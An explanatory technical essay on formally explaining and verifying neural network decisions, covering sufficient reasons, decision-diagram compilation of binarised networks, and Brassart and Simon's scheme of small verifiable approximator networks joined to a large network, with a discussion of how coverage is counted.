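# Explaining and formally verifying neural network decisions with small approximator networks, and measuring how many decisions are covered

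## What it means to explain, verify and cover a network's decisions

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through many small arithmetic steps, using numerical weights that training has adjusted to fit past examples. No programmer wrote the rule that a trained network follows, and in a network of any real size, nobody can read the rule off the weights. Two branches of computer science address this problem. In formal verification, researchers try to prove mathematically that a network's outputs meet a stated requirement. In formal explanation, they look for the parts of an input that were enough, on their own, to fix the output. The computation needed for both grows very quickly with the size of the network. In *Towards a Partial Coverage of Neural Network Explanations Using Approximation Networks*, Brassart and Simon, two computer scientists at the University of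 Bordeaux, therefore use small networks, called approximators, to decide the easier cases and a large network to handle the rest. The approximators are simple enough to analyze exactly. How much this split achieves depends on how many decisions the approximators take over and on how those decisions are counted.

### One decision as a logical function

A classifier is a program that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of classes, such as "approve" and "refuse" for a bank's loan applications. Suppose the bank records three yes-or-no facts about each applicant: whether they offer collateral, have a steady income, and have a clean repayment record. Collateral earns two points, each of the other facts earns one, and the bank approves anyone with at least two points. A single neuron in a network can work in much the same way, adding up weighted inputs and comparing the sum with a threshold.

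There are eight possible kinds of applicant, and the rule approves five of them: the four with collateral, and the one without it who has both a steady income and a clean record. We can therefore write the rule in logic instead of points, so that it approves anyone who has collateral, or who has both a steady income and a clean record. A function like this, with yes/no inputs and a yes/no output, is called a Boolean function. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) does the same with a medical classifier that computes the probability of pregnancy from three test results and answers yes at 0.90 or above. Although the classifier works with numbers, a logical formula can exactly represent its answers for all eight combinations of test results.

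Numerical features such as age must first be divided into brackets. Darwiche's second example is a decision tree (a flow chart of tests) that compares age only with 18 and 40, so three age brackets can replace the exact age without changing any answer. A network that takes in raw numbers has no such short list of cut-offs, so its designers usually have to choose the brackets first and train on those, which loses any distinctions within a bracket. A network is binarised if all its inputs and neuron outputs are 0 or 1, and it then computes a Boolean function even though its weights may be decimals.

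*Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) notes that the decision function of such a threshold classifier is total, meaning that it returns a decision for every combination of inputs. These include combinations no real applicant could have, such as being under 18 with twenty years of employment. An attempt to prove a property for all inputs can therefore fail because of a case that never arises.

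### Proof and testing

Suppose the bank wants to be certain that its program never refuses an applicant with collateral. It can run the program on past applications and look for such a refusal, but even after a thousand runs without one, the program could still refuse the next applicant with collateral. Formal verification would instead prove that the property holds for every input in a stated set. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) write the task as determining whether P(F, z) holds for all z in X, where F is the network, X is the set of inputs and P is the property.

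A proof applies only to the inputs in the set X. A proof about applicants with collateral, for example, gives no information about other applicants. Many proofs about image classifiers cover only one picture and those that differ from it by a tiny change in each pixel.

Failing to find a counterexample, even after a determined search, does not prove that none exists. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of problems in which the designers planted counterexamples that standard search methods have trouble finding. A tool that reports "safe" because its search found no counterexample will get some of these problems wrong.

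With three yes/no features, the bank can try all eight combinations. With 100 such features there are about 10³⁰, and with real-valued inputs there are infinitely many, so a verifier has to check whole regions of inputs at once. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) did this for prototype networks that produce collision-avoidance advice for unmanned aircraft. They proved, for instance, that a network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Each network has 300 neurons of a common type, the ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Once we fix which of these two cases applies to each neuron, only linear formulas remain and the question becomes easy. But 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, about 10⁹⁰. The Reluplex algorithm delays choosing between cases as long as it can, and many of the choices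 turn out to be unnecessary.

### Why verification is hard

Probably no method always avoids the explosion, because finding an input that violates a property is NP-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A computer can check a suspected counterexample quickly by running the network on it. Most of the time goes into finding one or showing that none exists.

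Katz and colleagues offered a proof of this in 2017. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in it and repaired them, and then showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Their construction turns a well-known logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle asks whether one can set n variables to true or false so that every clause in a list holds, where each clause offers three alternatives. For each variable x, which may take any value from 0 to 1, the network computes

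ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½),

which equals ½ if x is exactly 0 or 1 and is smaller in between. The network adds these terms up and subtracts a penalty for each clause that fails. Its output can therefore reach n/2 only if every variable is a clean true or false and every clause holds. A program that could always tell quickly whether the output can reach n/2 would solve every such puzzle quickly too. Unless P equals NP, no such program exists.

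This describes the worst case, and many networks are much easier to verify. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tool in the 2026 competition settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The people who proposed those problems also chose their time limits, so the result can't be generalised to all networks. The same report includes a harder test on six image classifiers trained with the aim of making them provably robust. Each of the 60,000 checks covered one image and its near neighbours, and 2,994 were unfinished after 1,000 seconds. For the worst of the six networks, 14% of checks were unfinished.

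Sälzer and Lange also prove that verification takes only polynomial time if the number of neurons such as ReLUs is limited to a fixed value, because the difficulty comes from the case distinctions at those neurons. This is a theoretical reason to verify small networks rather than large ones, though the polynomial bound can still include a very large constant.

### Sufficient reasons

Verification as described so far concerns a whole set of inputs, but an applicant is more likely to ask about one decision. A sufficient reason for a decision is a set of the applicant's own feature values that guarantees the decision whatever the other feature values are. If the bank approves someone with collateral, a steady income and a clean record, the collateral is a sufficient reason by itself because it brings the two points. The steady income and clean record together are another. Confirming either reason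 is also a verification task, where the input set is everyone who shares those values and the property is that they all get the same decision.

All three facts together also suffice, but that explanation isn't useful. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) points out that the entire input is always a sufficient reason, so people want much smaller ones. A sufficient reason is minimal if dropping any value from it would make it insufficient. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, reserve the term "sufficient reason" for minimal ones, whereas Refaeli and colleagues treat sufficiency and minimality as separate properties, which makes it easier to see what a given method guarantees.

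A minimal reason is not always the smallest one. Collateral alone is minimal, and so is the pair of income and clean record, which is twice the size. A common procedure starts with all the values and goes through them one by one, dropping a value whenever a verifier confirms that the rest still fix the decision. The result depends on the order, since testing collateral first leaves income and clean record, while testing income first leaves only collateral. Guaranteeing the smallest reason takes far more computation. According to Refaeli and colleagues, it can take exponentially many verification queries for general networks, each of them NP-hard.

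Refusals have sufficient reasons too. If an applicant has a steady income but no collateral and no clean record, the two missing items together guarantee a refusal, and the income is irrelevant.

An exact explanation is not always short. Darwiche and Hirth give a classifier with three features, X, Y and Z, that outputs yes when all three are present or when only Z is. For an input with all three, the only minimal reason is the complete input, because removing any one feature changes the answer to no. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) observes that a decision can also have exponentially many minimal reasons. Even a complete list of correct explanations may therefore be of little use to a reader.

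### Surrogates and substitutes

Finding exact reasons for a large network's decisions takes so much computation that many people instead train a second, simpler model, called a surrogate, to reproduce the network's answers, and then read the surrogate. The original network still makes the predictions. It is a black box in the sense that its decisions come with no exact explanation or proof. The degree to which the two models agree is usually called fidelity, as it is in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020).

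When the surrogate and the network disagree, the surrogate explains a decision that the network did not make. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that a surrogate that agrees with the network 90% of the time is wrong one time in ten, and the user does not know which time. Even when a surrogate gives the same answers as a model, it can misdescribe how the model works. In Rudin's example, a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate could match the model's answers fairly well while relying on race.

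High fidelity is also weak evidence that a surrogate predicts real outcomes well. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports linear surrogates that closely matched a network's outputs but predicted real outcomes less well than the network, and in some cases less well than a linear model fitted directly to the data.

Rudin goes further and holds that explanations cannot have perfect fidelity. That is a fair warning about surrogates trained by imitation, but it does not apply to exact translation. Darwiche and Hirth work with decision diagrams, which are graphs of yes/no tests. These diagrams give the same answer as the original classifier on every input, but their size is a problem.

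A substitute avoids the problem of fidelity by making the decision itself. In *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute*, Wang (2018) checks every case against a set of readable rules first. If a rule applies, its answer stands; otherwise the black box decides. A rule that decides a case explains that decision exactly, because it isn't imitating another model. The risk is that the substitute may be less accurate than the model it replaces, and no later step corrects its errors. Brassart and Simon at one point call their approximators "verifiable surrogates", but they are substitutes in this sense, because when an approximator answers yes, that answer is final.

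### Counting decisions

To see what we lose by using a substitute, we need to count each kind of error separately. Suppose the bank's program has judged 100 applicants and we know which of them would repay.

| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 30 | 6 | 36 |
| Refused | 10 | 54 | 64 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Precision is the share of approvals that are right (30 of 36, or 83%). Recall is the share of good applicants the program approves (30 of 40, or 75%). The false-positive rate is the share of bad applicants it approves (6 of 60, or 10%). A program that refuses everybody has a false-positive rate of zero but also a recall of zero, so neither rate is very informative without the other.

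Computing the same rates against a model's answers instead of the truth measures how often an explanation disagrees with the model. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) did this for LIME, a popular method that fits a simple surrogate around a single decision. When LIME's explanations were used as rules to predict the true model's approvals, their false-positive rates on three credit and loan datasets were 19.78%, 15.71% and 3.33%. The other explanation methods in the comparison all had false-positive rates of zero.

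Coverage is the share of decisions that the verifiable or interpretable component makes. Suppose a small verified network made 27 of the 36 approvals in the table, 24 of them to people who would repay, and a large network made all the other decisions. The small network then covers 27% of all applications, 75% of the approvals, and 80% of the correct approvals. Wang and *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) divide by all cases and call the result transparency, so a black box alone scores zero and a fully interpretable model scores one. Other authors use different denominators, so a coverage percentage is hard to interpret unless its denominator is stated.

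Coverage also counts mistaken decisions. Three of the 27 approvals went to people who would default, and a proof that the small network ignores gender holds for those three as well as for the other 24.

The approaches described below are translating a whole network into a decision diagram, using Brassart and Simon's approximators, using rule lists that pass the cases they don't cover to a black box, choosing for each image between a certified network and a more accurate one, and proving explanations for a large network without changing it. The questions for each approach are what the proof establishes, which decisions it applies to, what share of those decisions it covers, and how much accuracy is lost.

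## Turning a whole network into a decision diagram

The most thorough way to prove properties of a network is to convert all of it into a form that logical methods can handle. Compilation turns a binarised network into a graph of yes/no tests that gives the same answer on every input. Anything we prove about the graph holds for every decision the network makes, so coverage is 100% whichever set of decisions we measure it over. However, the graph can be enormous even for a small network, and working only with zeros and ones can make the network less accurate.

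### One neuron as a diagram

Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, compile networks whose neurons use a step activation. Such a neuron outputs 1 if its weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Training works badly with a sudden jump, so they train with a smooth S-shaped curve and put the steps in afterwards. One of their examples has three inputs, A, B and C, and outputs 1 when

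1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52.

| A | B | C | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.05 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.15 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.10 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 1 |

Four of the eight inputs give a 1: those that meet at least two of the three conditions A is 1, B is 1, and C is 0. Any two of these conditions guarantee a 1 and no single one does, so the minimal reasons for a positive output are "A and not C", "B and not C", and "A and B". The rule A + B − C ≥ 1 gives the same eight answers without the decimals.

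To draw the neuron as a diagram, we test A first, then B, then C. A full tree of these questions has seven tests. If A and B have the same value, the output is that value and we don't need to test C. If they differ, the output is 1 only if C is 0, so both branches can lead to the same test of C. That leaves four tests: one of A, two of B and one of C.

This is a reduced ordered binary decision diagram, or ROBDD. "Ordered" means that every path tests the variables in the same order, and "reduced" means that we have skipped tests that make no difference and merged duplicates. For a given function and order there is only one such diagram, and it is the most compact possible, as *Learning to Order BDD Variables in Verification* (2011) notes. Two networks therefore compute the same function exactly when their diagrams in the same order are identical.

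### Questions that become easy

Counting the positive inputs takes one pass through the diagram, from the bottom up. Half of the inputs that reach the test of C get an output of 1. Where A is 1, half of the inputs have B = 1 and get an output of 1 immediately, and the other half go on to the test of C, so three quarters get an output of 1. Where A is 0, the share is one quarter. The average is one half, or four inputs out of eight. The work grows with the number of tests in the diagram, which can be far smaller than the number of inputs.

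Checking a sufficient reason is just as quick. Suppose we fix A = 1 and C = 0 and follow both branches whenever the diagram tests B. Every path ends at 1, so these two values are a sufficient reason for that output. The procedure that drops feature values one at a time until the reason is minimal needs one such pass per feature, instead of one NP-hard query per feature.

We can also see at once from a reduced diagram whether a feature matters, because the diagram tests a feature only if that feature changes the output for some input. If a bank compiles its loan program into a reduced diagram and finds no test of gender, the gender entry does not affect the decision for any possible applicant. Without the diagram, deciding whether even a single neuron depends on one of its inputs is NP-hard, according to Shi and colleagues.

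They are mainly interested in a fourth question, which is how many inputs would have to flip to change the decision. For A = 1, B = 1, C = 0 the answer is two, since any single flip leaves two of the three conditions in place. For A = B = C = 1 it is one, because changing A is enough. In general, we go through the diagram and compare the two branches at each test. The branch that matches the input's actual value requires no flip, and the other requires one. We keep the route that reaches the opposite answer with the fewest total flips.

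### Joining the neurons

The output neuron of a network usually takes its inputs from other neurons instead of the original inputs, so Brassart and Simon build the diagram layer by layer. They first make a diagram for each neuron in terms of the layer before it. Then they replace each test of a hidden neuron with that neuron's own diagram, until only tests of the original inputs remain.

A small example comes from Bertossi and León (2023), in *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers*. Their network has three inputs and three hidden neurons:

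- The first hidden neuron turns on if at least two of these hold: input 1 is off, input 2 is off, input 3 is on.
- The second turns on if at least two inputs are off.
- The third turns on if at least two inputs are on.

The output is 1 if at least two of these conditions hold: the first hidden neuron is on, the second is on, and the third is off. Substituting the hidden neurons' formulas into the output formula gives an expression several lines long, but most of it cancels. The third neuron is off exactly when the second is on, so those two conditions always agree and determine the output, and the first neuron has no influence. The network outputs 1 when at most one input is on.

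Much less tends to cancel in larger networks. Each substitution can multiply the size of the diagram, and the intermediate diagrams can be much bigger than the final one.

Shi and colleagues use a more flexible graph, the sentential decision diagram (SDD). As *Proof Systems Based on Structured Circuits* (2026) explains, an SDD branches on several variables at once and groups some of their combinations. For the neuron above, we could branch on A and B together. If both are 1, the output is 1. If exactly one is 1, the output is 1 when C is 0. If both are 0, the output is 0. A tree over the variables, called a vtree, determines which groups the diagram may branch on, much as the variable order does for an ROBDD. Every ROBDD is also an SDD, and for some functions the smallest SDD is exponentially smaller than the smallest ROBDD.

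Counting remains easy. The cases exclude each other, so we can add their counts, and the two parts of each case share no variables, so we can multiply the counts of the parts. Here that gives 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 4 positive inputs, as before. Combining two SDDs with "and" or "or" takes time proportional to the product of their sizes. A compiler can therefore process a network's logic one gate at a time, although a long series of these steps may still take exponential time.

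### How large one neuron's diagram can get

For a neuron with n inputs, the diagram has at most about 2^(n/2) nodes. After we test the first i inputs, there are at most 2^i different running totals. The remaining n − i inputs can add at most 2^(n−i) different amounts, so we need to distinguish only about that many kinds of running total. The smaller of these two numbers limits the number of nodes at that level, and it is largest halfway through the inputs, where both equal 2^(n/2). This is about a thousand for 20 inputs and about 3 × 10³⁸ for 256.

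Whole-number weights give a much better bound. If W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold, the running total can take only about 2W relevant values at each of n levels, so the diagram has on the order of nW nodes. For the rule A + B − C ≥ 1, W is 4 and nW is 12, and the actual diagram has four tests.

We can turn decimal weights into whole numbers by multiplying them by 100, for example, and dropping the remaining decimals. Each further digit of precision makes W ten times larger. Shi and colleagues tried this on a single neuron with 256 inputs that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. It was about 97.8% accurate with one digit of precision and 98.6% with two, so rounding lost little accuracy. With five digits, all ten attempts at compilation ran out of memory. The diagram is exact only for the rounded neuron, so the rounded neuron must also be the one used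 to make the decisions.

The size of the diagram also depends on the order of the variables. For example, a function of ten pairs of inputs might be 1 when both members of at least one pair are 1. If the members of each pair are next to each other in the order, the ROBDD has 20 tests. If all the first members come before all the second members, it has about 2,000, because it has to record which first members were 1. *Fast OBDD Reordering using Neural Message Passing on Hypergraph* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2018) points out that finding the best order is NP-complete.

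Tang, Hatano and Takimoto (2023), in *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions*, use a related type of diagram that does not require searching for a variable order. The diagram is guaranteed to be small if the neuron has a large margin, meaning that the weighted sum stays far from the threshold relative to the total weight, but their method still takes time at least proportional to 2ⁿ because it goes through every possible input.

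Some single neurons have only exponentially large ROBDDs, whatever the variable order, so no algorithm can compile every network efficiently. *Polynomial Threshold Functions of Bounded Tree-Width* (Chubarian, Joyce and Turán, 2025) concludes that efficient compilation has to accept approximate diagrams. This gives up the method's main advantage, that the diagram always agrees with the network.

### A network for handwritten digits

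The main experiment in the 2020 paper uses black-and-white images of digits, each 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 256 yes/no inputs and about 10⁷⁷ possible images. Shi and colleagues trained a small network to tell 0 from 1, and it classified 98.74% of the test images correctly. They compiled it exactly, without rounding the weights, into an SDD with 5,900 nodes.

For one test image of a 0, the shortest sufficient reason is three white pixels. The network classifies any image with those three pixels white as a 0, whatever the other 253 pixels are. For an image of a 1, the reason is three patches of black pixels at the sides and two white pixels in the center.

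These guarantees are so broad that they make the network easy to fool. Shi and colleagues kept the three pixels from the 0 and filled in the rest to look like a 1, and the network still classified the image as a 0. This also worked in the other direction and with other pairs of digits. The explanations are correct, since those pixels do fix the decision, but they are also good evidence that the network had not learned what a 0 looks like. It relied on a few pixels that separate the zeros and ones in its training data, which was enough for 98.74% accuracy on ordinary handwriting.

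The SDD also made it possible to examine the whole network. Most pixels can push the decision in only one direction, so the network is still fairly simple. Some pixels never affect the decision. Many of these are at the right and bottom edges, where no neuron takes them as input. Another block, closer to the middle, feeds a neuron whose output has no effect on the final answer, like the first hidden neuron in Bertossi and León's example.

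### Averages over all inputs and over data

Shi and colleagues also trained two networks of the same design to tell the digit 1 from the digit 2, starting from different random weights. They then calculated how many pixels have to flip, on average, to change each network's answer.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test images | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Nodes in the SDD | 1,298 | 203 |
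| Average flips needed, all possible images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Average flips needed, test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |
| Most flips needed for any image | 27 | 13 |

The averages over all possible images are exact, although 10⁷⁷ images are too many to check one by one. The method starts with the set of all inputs that get a positive answer and removes any that a single flip would take out of the set. It repeats this step on the remaining set, counting the members each time. For the neuron with inputs A, B and C, the set starts with four combinations of values. Only A = 1, B = 1, C = 0 remains after the first round, and nothing remains after the second. Three of the positive combinations therefore need one flip to change the answer and one needs two, an average of 1.25. The average for the negative combinations is the same.

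The two networks have similar accuracy but different flip counts. Averaged over all possible images, Network 1 needs more than three times as many flips as Network 2, but averaged over test images, it needs 1.7 times as many.

The averages differ because the first one gives every possible image the same weight. Almost all possible images look like random static rather than handwritten digits, and a network may not be equally stable on both. Similarly, the small neuron's average over all eight inputs is 1.25, but if A and C were always 1 in practice, its average over real cases would be 1. For someone worried about tampering with real digits, the test-image average is the relevant one. It is 4.47 flips out of 256 pixels for the better network.

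Tang and colleagues also doubt that the average over all inputs means much in practice, and propose averaging over a sample. However, they treat the images in a dataset as a uniform random sample of all possible images. If handwritten digits were such a sample, the two averages for Network 1 would be nearly the same.

The same problem affects other uses of counting. Brassart and Simon suggest that exact counts could show whether a model gives positive decisions equally often to different protected groups. A plain count over an ROBDD gives a common type of applicant and an impossible one the same weight, so it could come out balanced for a model that treats real applicants very unequally. The count can be weighted. Bertossi and León note that their calculations remain efficient if each feature has its own probability, but only if the features are independent, and age and years of employment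 are not. Chubarian and colleagues measure the errors of their approximate diagrams using the input distribution generated by the classifier's own probability model, which is better than a uniform average as long as that model resembles reality.

Proofs that hold for every input do not have this weakness. If a program never uses gender, that is true for real applicants too, however they are distributed. The distribution matters only when we turn a result into an average or a percentage, so the share of all possible inputs covered is a poor measure of how many of a model's actual decisions are covered.

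### Larger networks

A year after the digit study, *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) reported much lower limits for networks with ordinary connections than the few hundred inputs that study might suggest. The weights in these networks are all +1 or −1, so each neuron only checks whether at least k of its n inputs have the right value. Its diagram has about k(n − k) nodes, which is never much more than a thousand for 64 inputs, so almost all the difficulty comes from combining the neurons.

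The largest network compiled for all possible inputs had 36 inputs and 25 hidden neurons in two layers. Compiling it took three hours and used 153 million diagram nodes. The network recognized only 27% of handwritten digits, partly because its images were 6 by 6 pixels. Guessing would get about 10%. Compilation of a network with 64 inputs and 10 hidden neurons had not finished after eight hours.

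Zhang and colleagues analyzed networks with 784 inputs and accuracies of 87% and 88%, but only for a limited set of images around one chosen image. In one example, the 28 pixels of the top row could vary freely while the rest stayed fixed. In the main tests, up to six pixels anywhere in the image could change. With six pixels, the set contains some 300 trillion images, which is still a negligible fraction of the 2⁷⁸⁴ possible ones. The exact counts for these sets were useful for checking estimates from an approximate counting tool, which should have stayed within a set margin of error at least 80% of the time. The estimate was outside that margin in 26 of 115 cases, or 23%.

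Shi and colleagues could compile a network with 256 inputs, while 64 were too many here, probably because of how their digit network is wired. Each neuron in its first layer takes input from only nine pixels, each neuron in the second layer takes input from four neurons in the first, and the last neuron has nine inputs. Different parts of the image hardly interact until the end, so the compiler can treat them almost separately. In the networks of Zhang and colleagues, every neuron takes input from the entire previous layer.

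They also found that the number of neurons per layer affects the computation needed more than the number of layers does. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, prove something similar for SHAP scores, which divide the responsibility for a decision among the features. For binarised networks with weights of +1 and −1, the scores can be computed in polynomial time if the number of neurons per layer is fixed, but the problem remains hard if only the number of layers is fixed. A narrow network with many layers is therefore a better candidate for exact analysis than a wide one with few.

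### Compilation times

Brassart and Simon measured how long their compiler takes on networks with one hidden layer and one output. In the first series of measurements, they fixed the number of hidden neurons at 10 and varied the number of inputs. In the second, they fixed the number of inputs at 15 and varied the number of hidden neurons.

| Number varied | Inputs varied (10 hidden neurons) | Hidden neurons varied (15 inputs) |
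|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.018 s | 0.80 s |
| 10 | 0.18 s | 3.39 s |
| 15 | 3.54 s | 18.40 s |
| 20 | 102.5 s | 115.3 s |
| 25 | 2,693 s | 956.8 s |

From 15 inputs onward, each extra input nearly doubles the time. If this continued, 30 inputs would take most of a day and 40 well over a year. Adding hidden neurons increases the time less at first, but the effect grows. Going from 5 to 10 hidden neurons multiplies the time by about four, and going from 20 to 25 multiplies it by eight.

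These figures come from one compiler and should not be taken as the limit of compilation. With 25 inputs there are about 34 million combinations, and an ordinary computer can run such a small network on all of them in seconds, while the compiler took 45 minutes. Zhang and colleagues compiled a network with 16 inputs and 32 hidden neurons in 0.78 seconds, though restricting the weights to +1 and −1 made their task easier. A better compiler could probably handle several more inputs in the same time, but if the time still doubled with each added input, it would soon become too slow as well.

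A slow compilation can still save time overall if people use the result often. Bertossi and León trained a network with 13 yes/no inputs and 13 hidden neurons to predict whether homes in a Californian district are expensive. Compiling it took 1.3 hours but had to be done only once. The final circuit had 18,671 nodes, more than twice the number of possible inputs (8,192), yet it cut the time for computing the SHAP scores of 100 districts from 7.7 hours to 4.2 minutes.

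Compilation is usually the wrong tool for answering a single yes/no question about a network, because verifiers that work on the uncompiled network can handle much larger networks. Shi and colleagues see the advantage of compilation in questions that require counting, such as the average number of flips.

### Recent directions

Work in 2025 and 2026 has focused more on other kinds of model and on approximation than on compiling bigger neural networks. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026) presents a faster compiler for classifiers that decide by computing probabilities, and extends the method to more than two classes. The compiled circuits are much smaller than the number of possible inputs.

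*Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) compiles random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. It also shows how to calculate the smallest number of feature flips that would reverse a decision, using a formula for all the sufficient reasons behind that decision. Each single feature value in the formula counts as one flip. We take the smallest number among parts joined by "and", since breaking one part is enough, and add the numbers for parts joined by "or", since we have to break them all. The neuron's output for A = 1, B = 1, C = 0 has the formula "(A or B) and (A or not C) and (B or not C)". Each bracket needs two flips, so the answer is two, as we found earlier.

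*Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) looks for approximations that can be made while the compiler is still building the circuit. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) instead learns a logical circuit from data and then translates it into a neural network, with no errors on inputs of 0 and 1. Starting from the logical form avoids the explosion, but this method cannot help with an existing network trained in the usual way.

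Brassart and Simon keep the usual direction but compile only the small approximators, so the main network stays a black box.

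## Joining small verifiable networks to a large one

Brassart and Simon build their system from several approximators and one large network, the main network. All of them receive the same features, and each outputs a number. The joined system, which they call the global model, outputs the largest of these numbers:

y = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, m)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the outputs of the approximators and m is the output of the main network. If every output is 0 or 1, the maximum is 1 whenever at least one of them is 1, so it is the same as a logical "or". In a bank, an application would be approved if any approximator approved it, whatever the main network's output. If none did, the main network's output would decide. The bank could run the approximators first and use the main network only for the remaining applicants.

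Whenever an approximator approves, the global model approves too, and we know this without analyzing the main network. Those approvals therefore have several useful properties, though fewer than Brassart and Simon suggest.

### Simple in places, complex overall

The method relies on Brassart and Simon's assumption that many real decision boundaries, the borders between inputs that get a yes and inputs that get a no, are "locally simple but globally complex". For example, a bank might find that nearly everyone with collateral repays, while repayment by people without it depends on a complicated mix of income, debts and job history. A small network could then handle the applicants with collateral. Brassart and Simon compare this to the Pareto principle and suggest that 80% of the complexity typically comes from 20% of the cases, but they offer this as an intuition and give no measurements.

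For some functions, a few inputs are never enough to determine the answer. Suppose 20 switches control a lamp, which is on when an odd number of them are up. Flipping any one switch changes the answer, so the only sufficient reason is the position of all 20, and any rule that looks at fewer switches is wrong half the time. The function still has a small decision diagram, with 39 tests, because the diagram only has to track whether the count so far is odd or even.

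Conversely, a simple boundary can require a large diagram. A single neuron separates its inputs with a flat cut through the input space, but for some neurons every ROBDD is exponentially large. An approximator needs both a region that a small network can learn and an ROBDD that a compiler can build, and a small network can learn some regions for which the ROBDD is too large to build.

Even where simple regions exist, they may be of little use. They may contain few actual applicants, or good and bad applicants may overlap there, so that a simple rule approves many people who then default. The simple regions may also contain refusals rather than approvals, and the maximum helps only with approvals. This happens when a lender refuses most applicants for obvious reasons and thinks hard about the rest.

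### What carries over

A maximum is never smaller than any of its parts, so for every input X and every approximator i,

y(X) ≥ xᵢ(X).

Joining other networks to an approximator can turn some of its no's into yes's, but never a yes into a no. If we have proved a property of the approximator that extra yes's could never break, the property also holds for the global model, whatever the main network is like. Otherwise, we would have to examine the main network before relying on the property.

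Sufficient reasons for a yes pass this test. If an approximator approves every applicant with collateral, the global model approves them all as well.

The number of flips needed to reverse an approximator's yes is also a minimum for the global model. If at least three features must flip before an approximator changes its yes to a no, every input up to two flips away still gets a yes from the approximator and therefore from the global model. The global model may need more flips than the approximator. Suppose one approximator approves whenever A is 1 and another whenever B is 1. For an applicant with both, one flip reverses either approximator, but reversing the global model takes at least two.

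Brassart and Simon's main example is gender. If an approximator provably ignores gender and approves a woman, the global model approves her and any man whose application is otherwise identical. Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as gender, would reverse it. They prove that a decision is unbiased exactly when at least one of its sufficient reasons contains no protected feature. An approximator that uses gender for some applicants can therefore make unbiased decisions about others, and these also carry over to the global model.

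Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, use the opposite inequality. They merge neurons in a large network to make a smaller one whose output is never less than the large one's. If the small network's output never exceeds some limit, neither does the large network's. A proof that the small network's output always stays above some value would not help, because the large network's could still fall below it. If the small network exceeds the limit for some input, they check whether the large one also does for that input. If not, they split some of the merged neurons and retry.

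Their small network only helps with the proof, whereas an approximator replaces the main network and can approve an applicant whom the main network would refuse. Brassart and Simon's guarantee therefore applies to the global model, not the main network.

### An example with three inputs

The neuron with inputs A, B and C from the previous section can serve as an approximator. It outputs 1 if at least two of these three conditions hold: A = 1, B = 1, C = 0. Suppose the main network adds an output of 1 for the input A = 1, B = 0, C = 1.

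| A | B | C | Approximator | Main network | Global model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

The approximator covers four of the five inputs that get a yes, or 80%, counting each input once. If half of the bank's actual approvals had the input the approximator misses (A = 1, B = 0, C = 1), it would cover 50% of them.

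For the input A = 1, B = 0, C = 0, the approximator's only minimal reason is "A and not C". This reason is also sufficient for the global model, but it is not minimal there. The global model outputs 1 for all four inputs with A = 1, so A alone is sufficient. We had to know the main network's output for another input to discover this. That is easy with three features, but for a real network it would require the kind of analysis the method is meant to avoid.

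An explanation with an unnecessary item can mislead people. Darwiche and Hirth call a feature value necessary if it appears in every sufficient reason for a decision, and they prove that changing a single necessary value reverses the decision. For the approximator, C = 0 is necessary here. A bank that relied on the approximator's explanation might tell the applicant that the answer would have been no if C had been 1, which is false for the global model.

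The main network can also correct a fault in an approximator. If C is a protected feature, the approximator's decision about this applicant is biased, because changing C reverses it. But the global model approves the applicant whatever the value of C, so a fault in an approximator does not prove that the global model has a fault.

### What does not carry over

Brassart and Simon argue more broadly that if an approximator satisfies a formal property, the global model satisfies it on every input the approximator accepts. They list fairness, monotonicity and adversarial robustness as examples, but the claim holds for only some properties of these kinds.

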